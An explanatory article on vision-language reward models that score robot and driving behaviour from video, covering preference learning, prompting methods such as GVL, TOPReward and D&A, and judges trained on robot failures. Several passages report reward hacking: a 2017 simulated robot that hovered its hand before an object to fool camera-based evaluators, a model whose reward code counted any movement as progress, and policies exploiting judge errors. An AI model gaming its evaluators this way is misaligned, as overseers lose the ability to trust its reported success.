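# Vision-language reward models as judges of robots, driving and other physical behaviour

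## What a reward model is and how it came to judge robots and cars

A reward model is a learned function that takes a description of a task and a record of what a machine did, and returns a score for how well the machine did the task. Reward models became familiar through chatbot training. Since 2025, a growing number have judged robots and cars from camera images. Most of these build on a vision-language model (VLM), which is pretrained on images, video and text and can answer questions about images and video. A reward model in this role is also called a judge.

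### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

A policy is the system that chooses a machine's actions. A robot arm's policy turns the latest camera images, and usually an instruction such as "put the cube on the plate", into movements. A car's policy produces a trajectory, the planned path over the next few seconds. A rollout is one recording, usually a video, of a policy carrying out a task.

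A reward is a number that measures how good a moment or a whole rollout was. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward is the only description of the goal in this process, so if it is high for the wrong behaviour, the policy learns that behaviour.

Engineers traditionally wrote the reward by hand, one formula per task. For a robot placing a bowl on a plate, the formula might combine the bowl's distance to the plate with a check that the bowl is resting on the plate and the gripper is open. In a simulator, the formula can use the privileged state, which includes exact positions, contacts and forces that a camera does not record. Good formulas are still hard to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated one-legged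 robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours on a formula that multiplied backward roll by a factor built from height and velocity. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than a version trained on about 900 judgments that one person made in less than an hour.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method behind those 900 judgments comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The policy then trains on the network's predicted rewards, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning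 on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. OpenAI also used it to train an agent in the racing game Enduro to keep level with the other cars, although the game's own score rewards overtaking them.

The step from choices to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden utility u, and it makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in utility:

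P(A preferred to B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Christiano and colleagues define a clip's utility as the sum of its predicted rewards. If two clips have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the better clip's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the network puts the chosen clip ahead by 2 and 2.13 if it puts it behind by 2, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the difference is obvious.

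The formula uses only the difference between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility does not change the result. A score learned this way has no natural zero, and a score of 0.7 does not mean that a task is 70% complete. The score can be used to rank items like those in the training comparisons, but for little else.

### From text to physical scenes

Language models are trained in the same way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising and proposing a new deadline; the other says, in effect, that professors have to deal with it. A labeller prefers the first. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any response to a prompt, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses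 that score well. The reward model takes the full text of each response as input, and generating another response takes very little compute.

In the physical world the outcome lies in the scene, and the judge sees only images of the scene. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write an embodied reward model as a map from an instruction c and a sequence of observations o to one score per moment:

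R(o₁, …, oₙ; c) = (r₁, …, rₙ)

A score for every moment is called a dense reward, though some judges return only a single score for the end of the rollout. The judge's input doesn't include the cube's position or the force of the grip, so it has to infer both from pixels, typically from a camera beside the robot and another on its wrist. Judging text differs only in degree, because a language assistant that runs software tools also does part of its work out of the evaluator's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses that case formally.

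Physical trials are also slower and riskier. While one person spent under an hour judging backflips, the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. A single physical robot would need almost three days of uninterrupted motion to gather as much, and its failures could break things. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robot policies, describes two further differences between physical tasks and mathematics or code. A verdict is often needed before the task ends, since one bad action can damage the hardware. Physical success also comes in degrees, as when two robots both deliver a cup but one spills half of its contents.

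Researchers developed general-purpose judges of robots within a few years. In 2022 and 2023, systems such as ZSRM and RoboCLIP measured how well camera observations matched a written goal or a demonstration, and used the match as the reward. RL-VLM-F (2024) kept the 2017 procedure but used a VLM instead of a person to make the pairwise comparisons. Newer judges, including ReWiND, RoboReward, Robo-Dopamine and Robometer, are trained on recordings of robots doing many different tasks.

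In driving, too, people did the judging first. Wan and colleagues describe HG-DAgger, a system in which a human driver watched the policy and took over in unsafe states, giving it corrective examples to train on. The takeovers also set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that it could flag similar situations later. Tian and colleagues link the current demand for general judges to the arrival of large pretrained policies in driving and household robotics, which are designed and trained much like language models. These policies attempt more tasks than anyone can write reward formulas for.

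### What people use the scores for

A score has four main uses. The first is training, where the algorithm searches for the policy parameters whose rollouts get the highest expected score. The second is choosing actions without changing the policy. The policy proposes several actions, the judge scores what each would lead to, and the robot carries out the best one. The third is filtering data, where developers use scores to pick out good recordings, or good stretches of a recording, for later training. The fourth is monitoring during execution. For example, SAFE computes a running failure score from the policy's internal features and raises an alarm once the score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts.

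These uses differ in what they require of a judge. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that selection needs only the right order among the candidates. The paper surveys 114 methods and introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of real-robot videos. Training requires the most of a judge, because the policy keeps searching for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. Selection can go wrong too. In one study that the survey cites, a judge poorly matched to its job cut a policy's simulated success to under a fifth on instructions designed to provoke errors.

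Liang and colleagues sort the methods by what the score measures. Suppose a robot has to put two cans in a box. It has placed one and just dropped the other on the table.

- Is it done? No. RoboReward answers a graded version of this question, with a mark from 1 to 5 for the end of an episode.
- How far along is it? About halfway. ProcVLM first writes out the actions that remain and then gives progress as a number between 0 and 1.
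- Which is better? The moment before the drop was better than the moment after it. Robo-Dopamine compares a before state with an after state and returns a signed step between −1 and 1, which for a drop should be negative.
- What return is still expected? Perhaps nearly as much as before, if this policy usually picks up what it drops. The answer depends on who carries on with the task as well as on where the cans are. The survey puts estimates of the remaining time in the same family, such as RynnValue's count of seconds to completion.

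A fifth family combines several answers; Robometer uses one underlying model to return progress, success and a preference between two rollouts. Progress in the strict sense tracks the task state, meaning which of the task's conditions hold at a given moment, regardless of the motion that led there. It should therefore fall when the can falls, while expected return may hardly move, and both judges would be right. Someone who mistakes expected return for progress will conclude that the judge missed the drop.

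### Why one image does not fix depth

All of these answers rest on images, and an image flattens the scene. For an object facing the camera, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence*, start from the standard pinhole formula

h = fH / Z

where H is the object's real height, Z its distance from the camera, f the focal length in pixels and h the height of its image in pixels. The same formula holds for width. Take a focal length of 600 pixels and a cube 4 cm wide. At 1.00 m the cube spans 600 × 0.04 / 1.00 = 24 pixels. At 1.05 m it spans 22.9. A gap of 5 cm between gripper and cube, easily enough to miss a grasp, therefore changes the cube's width by about one pixel if the gap runs along the camera's line of sight. The same 5 cm sideways would move the cube by 30 pixels.

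Judges usually work with less resolution than this. Shrinking an image also shrinks its focal length in pixels, so if the frame goes from 640 pixels wide to 256, the cube spans 9.6 pixels at the nearer distance and 9.1 at the farther one. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts Robometer to frames of 256 by 256 pixels, which the model divides into an 8 by 8 grid, so it has to detect a half-pixel difference within a cell 32 pixels across. The paper gives an example in which misjudging depth would reverse the verdict, because a cube on top of another can look much like a cube behind it, and only the first is a finished stack.

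An object's size in pixels is also ambiguous. A 4.2 cm cube at 1.05 m spans exactly 24 pixels, as does the 4 cm cube at 1.05 m through a lens with a focal length of 630 pixels. Higher resolution cannot separate these cases by size alone. Knowing how big things usually are helps, but Zhang and colleagues show that it does so only when the focal length is stable. They trained a VLM to locate objects in three dimensions, then changed only the size of the test images. At 0.8 times the original size, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) fell from 45.7 to 24.3. Their formula explains the drop, since a model that assumes the old focal length will place an object 2 m away at 2.5 m.

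Specialised depth models do better but still make serious errors. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, with and without the camera's parameters where the models allowed it. An image counted as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The best of the 18 resulting evaluations failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. One known length in the picture could in principle correct this, which is encouraging for a robot workcell, where someone can measure the table. But at one metre, a factor of 1.25 is an error of 20 cm or more, so an image can pass this test even if its depth estimates are too inaccurate to judge a 5 cm gap.

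In a failure case from *InstructVLA* (2025), a robot policy that received only a third-person image missed its grasp although the gripper appeared aligned with the object. A reward model using the same camera would also have had trouble noticing the miss.

The best-known example is older than VLM judges. In 2017, OpenAI described training a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned their error. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge by eye. The post offers the case as an illustration and doesn't report how often it happened. The evaluators knew what a grasp is but couldn't tell from the camera's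 view whether the robot had made one, so a better reward model fitted to the same judgments would have learned the same mistake.

Researchers disagree about where a judge's knowledge of the physical world should come from. Some rely on the general pretraining of a VLM, some on recordings of robots failing, some on explicit rules over measured state, and some on geometry from vision foundation models, which are large pretrained image models whose internal features other systems reuse. These researchers also differ on whether scores reflect what happened, how much the cameras miss, whether the judges recognise physical limits, and whether a score remains meaningful once a policy has trained to maximise it.

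## The case for asking a general vision-language model

Using an existing general VLM as the judge takes the least work. Its training data cover far more objects, rooms and household chores than any collection of robot recordings, so it may be able to judge tasks that no robot has tried before. Given the instruction "turn on the light bulb", one such judge, which needed no labelled robot videos, wrote its own definition of success. It said that the bulb must be lit, which requires a cord in the power strip and a switch in the "on" position.

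The example is from *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which also gives practical reasons to prompt a general model rather than train a judge on robot data. Training requires recordings of failures, which are scarce, and developers have to repeat it for every new base model. They also need to download the model's weights, which rules out many of the strongest models. A prompt works on any model that accepts video, so developers can use it with a better model as soon as one comes out.

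Most of the research has gone into the narrower problem of getting a usable number out of a model built for another purpose.

### Matching a picture to a sentence

The first answer used CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. Both encoders produce vectors in the same space, and CLIP's training pushed the vectors of matching pictures and captions together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the closeness of the two vectors as the reward, a method known as VLM-RM:

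R(s) = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖)

Here s is the vector of the current camera frame, and g is the vector of a sentence describing the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is the cosine of the angle between s and g.

Much of s has nothing to do with the task, because the background and the lighting also shape it. The paper therefore adds a baseline sentence with vector b, for example "a humanoid robot", and scales all vectors to length 1. The line through b and g then stands for the change that matters, and the reward becomes

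R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point on that line closest to s. With α = 0 this is the plain cosine again. With α = 1 only the frame's position along the line counts, and everything else in the picture drops out.

These rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, especially when the baseline sentence was used. They were enough for a simulated humanoid to learn most of the tasks the researchers tried. Larger CLIP models were clearly better judges, an early sign that judging improves with the underlying model.

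VLM-RM is now mainly of historical interest. It scores one frame at a time, so it cannot distinguish a robot about to grasp a cup from one that has just dropped it if the two frames look alike. It also scores each frame as a whole, and Liang and colleagues note that this averages away small changes in the scene. Its successors use VLMs that take in a series of frames and answer a question about them.

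### Why shuffle the frames?

The obvious approach is to ask such a model how complete the task is in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that plain prompting gave no meaningful estimates, and they suspected that the order of the frames was the cause. VLMs train on videos that run forwards. Most robot demonstrations end in success, so a model can write 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 for five frames without using the pictures and still look accurate.

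Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames. The prompt gives the task, the first frame, which marks zero progress, and then the remaining frames in random order. It can also include worked examples. The VLM writes a completion value for each frame in turn and can use all the frames and its own earlier values as it does so. A program then puts the values back in time order. If the frames are shown in the order 1, 5, 3, 2, 4, values that rise steadily in that order would give frame 5 a value of 25 and frame 4 a value of 100, so only a model that uses the content of the frames can produce a sensible curve.

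The usual measure of such curves is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a judge's scores and the time order of the frames, which runs from −1 to 1. A good judge should have a high VOC on successful demonstrations, but so does any score that simply rises with time.

GVL's performance depends heavily on the underlying model. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran it on 33 robot datasets from the Open X-Embodiment collection. It reached a VOC of 0.572 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.218 with Qwen3-VL-8B and −0.019 with Molmo2-8B, the last two both open models. Molmo2-8B's average error was 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what a model would get by giving every frame the same value at one end of the scale.

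### Reading the probability of one word

Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models took in the videos well enough but were bad at writing numbers. TOPReward therefore asks for no number. The prompt contains the video so far, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "True":

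r(t) = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

To get a curve, the method repeats the question for longer and longer stretches of the video. It then rescales the values within each rollout so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The table shows an example with invented probabilities for two rollouts of "put the cube on the plate".

| Share of the video shown | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
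|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: probability of "True" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Success: logarithm | −4.61 | −3.00 | −1.20 | −0.22 |
| Success: rescaled | 0 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Failure: probability of "True" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Failure: logarithm | −4.61 | −3.91 | −3.22 | −3.51 |
| Failure: rescaled | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.79 |

The rescaled score of the failed rollout reaches 1, although the model never put the probability of success above 4%. Only the raw logarithms distinguish the two rollouts. Rescaling also requires the whole video, so it cannot be used to compute rewards while the robot is still moving.

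On the same 33 datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.218 with GVL and 0.874 with TOPReward, while Molmo2-8B scored −0.019 and 0.525. Robometer, which was trained on robot data, scored 0.838. The two open models had the same weights under both methods, so much of the information must already have been in them, and GVL's way of querying them failed to extract it. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that general pretraining supplies most of what a judge needs.

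TOPReward also did well at telling success from failure. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a combined score from several prompts with Qwen3-VL-32B ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer. In another test, a robot arm learned six tasks from demonstrations weighted by increases in the score. Counting partial successes, the arm completed the equivalent of 40.7 out of 60 trials, compared with 28.7 when all demonstrations had equal weight.

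The raw score is still not a success probability. On successful videos with the right instruction it averaged −1.68, a typical probability of only 19%. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such scores a semantic prior rather than a calibrated progress reward, and notes that they often need rescaling or thresholds before use.

### Describing first and scoring afterwards

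GVL and TOPReward tend to assume success, a weakness that matters more for training than for ranking demonstrations. Tian and colleagues ran GVL on GPT-5 and found that the reward kept rising while a robot spilled nuts beside the plate. In another example, Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each step. The model wrote a short program that measured how many pixels changed between frames, so any movement would have counted as progress.

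Their remedy, D&A (short for Describe and Assess), splits the work into separate calls so that the part that watches the video doesn't receive the task:

1. A first call takes the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene, relevant or not.
2. A second call gets the video and this list, without the instruction, and describes what happens in each sampled frame.
3. A third call gets the instruction and the descriptions, without the video. It first writes down what the finished scene would look like and then scores each frame from 0 to 100 against that standard.

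Blind description beat asking the model directly only when it included the list of objects. Memmel and colleagues measured how well each version ranked rollouts on RBM-EVAL-OOD, a benchmark that came with Robometer. They used Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Asking Gemini 3.7 Flash directly scored 0.486. Blind description with a written success standard scored slightly lower, at 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered or named them too vaguely to identify. Adding the list raised the score to 0.626.

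With stronger models, the method outperforms the trained judges. On the same benchmark, it scored 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra, against 0.648 for Robometer. A score of 0.714 means that about 86% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties. The researchers also built their own benchmark, D&A-Bench, which has 54 videos of 14 tasks, such as weighing out exactly 16 g of coffee beans. The method scored 0.790 on it. With the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash it scored 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Robometer, 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. Plain prompting scored about 0.44 there, well ahead of GVL, so the 2024 finding that a model needs shuffled frames to produce anything useful no longer holds.

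The scores also worked as a training signal. A robot policy told to put fruit in a bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. About 90 minutes of reinforcement learning on D&A's scores raised its success rate to 100%. Training on TOPReward's scores instead, which were high for the cone as well as the banana, left it at 5%. A general model can also return an explanation with its score. When a planner that writes robot programs received D&A's account of each failed attempt, its success rate in simulation rose from 40.6% to 51.4%.

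Plain prompting and D&A have largely improved with newer models. On RBM-EVAL-OOD, plain prompting rose from 0.278 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.515 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and D&A improved with model capability across 28 models from four families. TOPReward shows no steady gain. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, its VOC was lower with the larger Qwen model (0.864) than with the smaller one (0.942). Small differences in score are weak evidence, since changing only the reasoning setting of Gemini 3.5 Flash moved D&A from 0.517 to 0.609. D&A's advantage over plain prompting also shrinks as models improve. On RoboRewardBench, the two methods tied when using GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

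A "general" model may already have been trained on robot data. With Gemini 4 Argon, D&A scored no better than plain prompting on RBM-EVAL-OOD, although it helped on D&A-Bench. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained the model on the RBM-EVAL-OOD data. They have no proof, but Google markets the model for this kind of work. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists dense value functions and progress estimation among its uses. If they are right, some of the apparent gains from general pretraining come from robot data that others collected.

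Cost and speed also limit the approach. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, D&A takes about 24 seconds and costs about 3.5 cents per rollout, and it scores a rollout only after it ends. That is acceptable for filtering data or training between attempts, but much too slow for stopping an arm before it knocks something over.

### Success detection in Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind sells a faster model for that kind of monitoring, Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026. It plans a robot's steps, hands the movements to a separate policy and checks whether each step has worked. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that its success detection now runs on raw video instead of still images, so that it can catch spills, slips and misalignments as they happen. They report that it had the highest accuracy of the models they compared, on both images and video.

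In the first of two related tests, the model sorts frames into five levels of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and gets 57.4% right. Random guessing would get 20%. Hansen and Xu report that this beats competing frontier models, but the model still misclassifies more than two frames in five. In the second test, it identifies the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy is 91.3%, and it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. Recognising an event appears to be much easier for the model than judging how far along a task is, which fits how people use it to decide when to move on to the next step.

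ER 2 is only partly an example of a judge without robot-specific training. Its users don't have to supply labels, but according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training data for embodied reasoning tasks. In the card, Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on the model in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transport.

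### When the wording changes

A reward model that is given its task as a sentence may score the same robot behaviour differently when the sentence is reworded. "Put the cube on the plate" and "place the block onto the dish" can describe the same outcome, and a good reward model should give it the same score for either wording.

The harm from a new wording depends on how the score is used. Suppose it lowers the log probability in TOPReward by 1 for every rollout. The ranking stays the same, so choosing the best of several rollouts is unaffected. But a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.29, so a system that counts anything above 0.5 as success would reject a finished task.

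Prompt formatting can change which moments of a rollout a model scores higher, even when the task description stays the same. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. When Chen and colleagues put their question inside one, the VOC of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.945 to 0.500, and that of Molmo2-8B from 0.652 to 0.523. VOC depends only on the order of the scores within a rollout, so the template must have changed that order rather than just shifting all scores equally. Gemini's programming interface always applies a template, which may partly explain why TOPReward scored only 0.430 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

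Which model output is used as the score also matters. Chen and colleagues tried using the probability that the model assigns to the words of the instruction after seeing the video. This worked less well, and they suspect the reason is that an apple in view makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

D&A-Bench covers paraphrases by giving each task one handwritten instruction and nine rewordings by Gemini 3 Flash. D&A came out ahead with all ten wordings in the test, which is somewhat reassuring. But the benchmark gives each judge a single score, which doesn't separate the effect of wording from other errors. Gemini also had the original sentence and a picture of the scene, so its rewordings are probably less varied than what people would type.

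A judge's score should stay stable when the instruction is paraphrased, but it also has to fall when the instruction describes a different task. A judge that ignored the instruction would pass only the first test. The evidence on the second conflicts. Chen and colleagues paired videos with wrong instructions, and TOPReward's average score dropped from −1.68 to −5.04. In a matching test with 20 tasks, TOPReward put 42% of its weight on the correct pairs and Robometer put 15%, where chance would give 5%. Memmel and colleagues found nearly the opposite on their two benchmarks. The trained judges and D&A separated right from wrong pairs, but the older methods without training, including TOPReward, did not. The two groups used different videos and normalised the scores differently, which may explain part of the conflict. The ice cream cone example suggests that the problem is real, though, since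 TOPReward rewarded the wrong object often enough to stop a robot from learning.

D&A addresses this with strict rules about wording in its last prompt. The assessor may not rename an object in the scene to fit the task, or accept a different object because it could serve the same purpose. These rules make the judge less likely to accept a wrong object, but the score still depends on the text description and can be no more precise than it. When a robot poured 14.8 g of coffee beans instead of 16 g, the scale's display made the error easy to describe, and D&A gave the attempt 92 out of 100. Memmel and colleagues concede that exact distances and spatial relationships are much harder to describe.

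## The case for training judges on robot failures

General VLMs are trained on far more of the world than any robot encounters, but on few examples of robots failing at household tasks. Tian and colleagues argue that this shortage makes judges too generous, and that general pretraining doesn't make up for it. Bad examples for a chatbot's reward model are abundant, but robot failures are harder to collect because a robot has to act out each one. Most robot policies also learn by imitating experts, so the people who assemble robot datasets usually discard failed attempts. In the remaining videos, movement towards the goal ends in success, so a judge trained on them has few examples from which to learn to lower its score when a robot does damage on the way to the goal.

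In one example, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and set it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three judges tested kept rising.

### Agreement with human evaluators

The main evidence comes from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues paired attempts at the same task that had different human scores, and counted how often a judge ranked the two in the same order as the person had. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which has a general VLM (here GPT-5) rate shuffled frames. On picking up and placing objects, the judges got 72% to 77% of pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to the low-to-mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects over, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools,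 such as wiping a whiteboard.

These figures show that the judges disagree with people, and more so on harder tasks. Rankings cannot show whether the scores are too high overall, so the evidence that the judges score too generously comes from individual videos like the one with the lid.

The scoring rule may also explain some of the errors, since Tian and colleagues added up a judge's scores over the whole rollout. Suppose one robot works slowly but finishes, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Another nearly finishes and then drops the object, with scores of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The judge lowers its score after the drop, but the failed rollout still has the higher total, 2.3 against 1.8.

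### Failure examples in the prompt

If judges lack experience of failure, showing them examples of it should help. Tian and colleagues tried this with GVL, which needs no retraining because the examples can go into the prompt. They first added only text, using a language model to summarise evaluators' comments on a task into typical mistakes, such as grasping the right object but failing to let go. This made little difference. Adding videos of robots making those mistakes raised accuracy by about 8% on picking and pushing tasks, where failures are usually easy to see, but did little for harder tasks.

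The largest gains came when the prompt also gave a score for every moment of the failed video. Accuracy then rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. When a robot dropped a wiper in one rollout, GVL's score fell sharply only if its prompt included such a scored example. To produce these scores, the researchers asked GVL to score the same pair of rollouts ten times and kept an answer that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, so the evaluator only had to give one preference per pair.

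The examples came from the same tasks the judge then assessed, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks. All three versions of the prompt also used failures, so it is unclear whether scored successes would have helped as much. Failure examples are also not the only way to improve a judge. D&A gives a general VLM no failure examples, but with models newer than GPT-5 it ranks rollouts better than Robometer, a judge trained partly on failures.

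Tian and colleagues also consider a cheaper alternative to collecting failures, having judges estimate their own uncertainty. They object that someone with only recordings of successes can hardly measure how often a judge accepts a failure. This seems right, and it applies to testing a judge as much as to training one.

### Playing successes backwards

Because real failures are expensive to collect, several groups have tried making artificial ones from successful recordings. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this by playing part of a video in reverse. If a robot picks up a cup and the video then runs backwards for a few frames, the robot appears to lose the cup.

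ReWiND's basic training target is the share of the video that has passed. For a successful video with T frames, the score at frame t should be t/T. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the score should be 0 throughout. A judge trained on this alone could learn that scores for a matching video always rise. The rewinding step therefore picks a random frame i, plays the video forwards to that point, and then plays k frames in reverse. For frames o and instruction c, the loss is

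Σₜ₌₁…ᵢ (R(o₁ … oₜ; c) − t/T)² + Σₜ₌₁…ₖ (R(o₁ … oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁ … oᵢ₋ₜ; c) − (i − t)/T)²

If a 10-frame video plays forwards to frame 6 and then back three frames, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each reversed frame gets the same value it had when played forwards, so the judge has to lower its score as the robot undoes its work.

The judge is a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained it on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, plus part of the Open X-Embodiment collection. They then tested how well it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.82. It fell to 0.56 without rewinding and to 0.18 without the demonstrations from the robot's own workspace. The drop to 0.18 matters for the RoboArena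 result because Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment alone.

Successful videos can be a misleading test, as one variant of the network shows. When it received the position of every frame, its scores correlated more closely with time on successful demonstrations of new tasks (0.85 instead of 0.79), but it ranked successes and failures less accurately (0.71 instead of 0.82). The researchers suspect that it had learned to raise the score whatever the video showed, and they kept only the first frame's position.

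ReWiND's scores were good enough to train policies. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With VLC, an earlier judge that learns to score later frames higher, success went from 8% to 10%. A person also signalled each success during training, so the policies did not learn from the judge's scores alone.

### Signed steps between two states

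Robo-Dopamine, which scores the step between a before and an after state, also gets its backward examples from successful recordings. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show the model the start and the finished task as well. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, the training target for a step from state p to state q is

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p)) for a step forwards

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / Φ(p) for a step backwards

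A step from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the robot has covered half of the remaining distance. The reverse step gives −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25, because the robot has lost a quarter of its progress. To recover progress from the first value, a program reverses the formula: 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The total stays between 0 and 1 however many steps the program combines, but it could fall outside this range if the model predicted plain differences.

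The values of Φ depend on human annotation. People mark when each subtask ends, and the training pipeline samples the same number of states from every subtask. In a task with four subtasks, each counts for a quarter of the progress even if one takes ten times as long as another. Under ReWiND's target of t/T, the slow subtask would count for most of the progress. The annotated recordings cover about 3,400 hours and yield 35 million training pairs.

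Small errors add up over a long chain of steps, so the judge also compares each state directly with the start and with the finished task, then averages these two estimates with the step-by-step one. On 180 real rollouts of three tasks, split evenly between successes, partial successes and failures, the judge classified 92.8% correctly, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. With a single camera view, it matched GPT-5's 83.9%, so training on robot data did not by itself make it more accurate than GPT-5.

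Tan and colleagues adapt the judge to each new task with one human demonstration. Policies trained on the adapted judge's rewards succeeded 95.2% of the time across eight real tasks, compared with 68.0% for policies trained only on whether an attempt succeeded. In a separate test on three tasks, skipping the adaptation cut success from 85.0% to 63.2%. The unadapted judge sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones on unfamiliar tasks.

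### Changing the instruction

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also turns successful recordings into failure examples by changing the instruction and leaving the video as it is. One VLM describes the video, and a language model then writes instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the video shows a robot placing a pepper in a pot, "Place pepper in the shelf" would earn partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" would earn none. Another VLM check removes instructions that don't fit the video or deserve a different grade from the one assigned.

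The pipeline also cuts successful videos short, so that the robot appears to stop partway. All examples get a grade for the state at the end:

- 1: nothing relevant to the task has changed.
- 2: there is a small change towards the goal, but far from enough.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement is missing.
- 4: only one minor requirement is missing.
- 5: the scene meets every requirement.

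Lee and colleagues chose grades over yes-or-no verdicts after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained with a learned progress score improved almost as fast as those trained with the simulator's true reward, but policies trained with a learned yes-or-no signal did noticeably worse. Five grades worked as well as a continuous score and were easier for people to assign consistently. The final training set has 45,072 graded episodes, including RoboArena rollouts with real failures and grades derived from human scores.

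The researchers fine-tuned two open VLMs on this set, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 others on RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, all with labels checked by a person. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.665 grades, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The smaller RoboReward model was fourth at 0.845, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a forerunner of ER 2, was eleventh at 0.906. The competing models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer general VLMs may now do better than RoboReward. Errors also varied widely between robots. On recordings from one two-armed robot, the best model was off by 1.394 grades, enough to confuse a finished task with a half-finished one.

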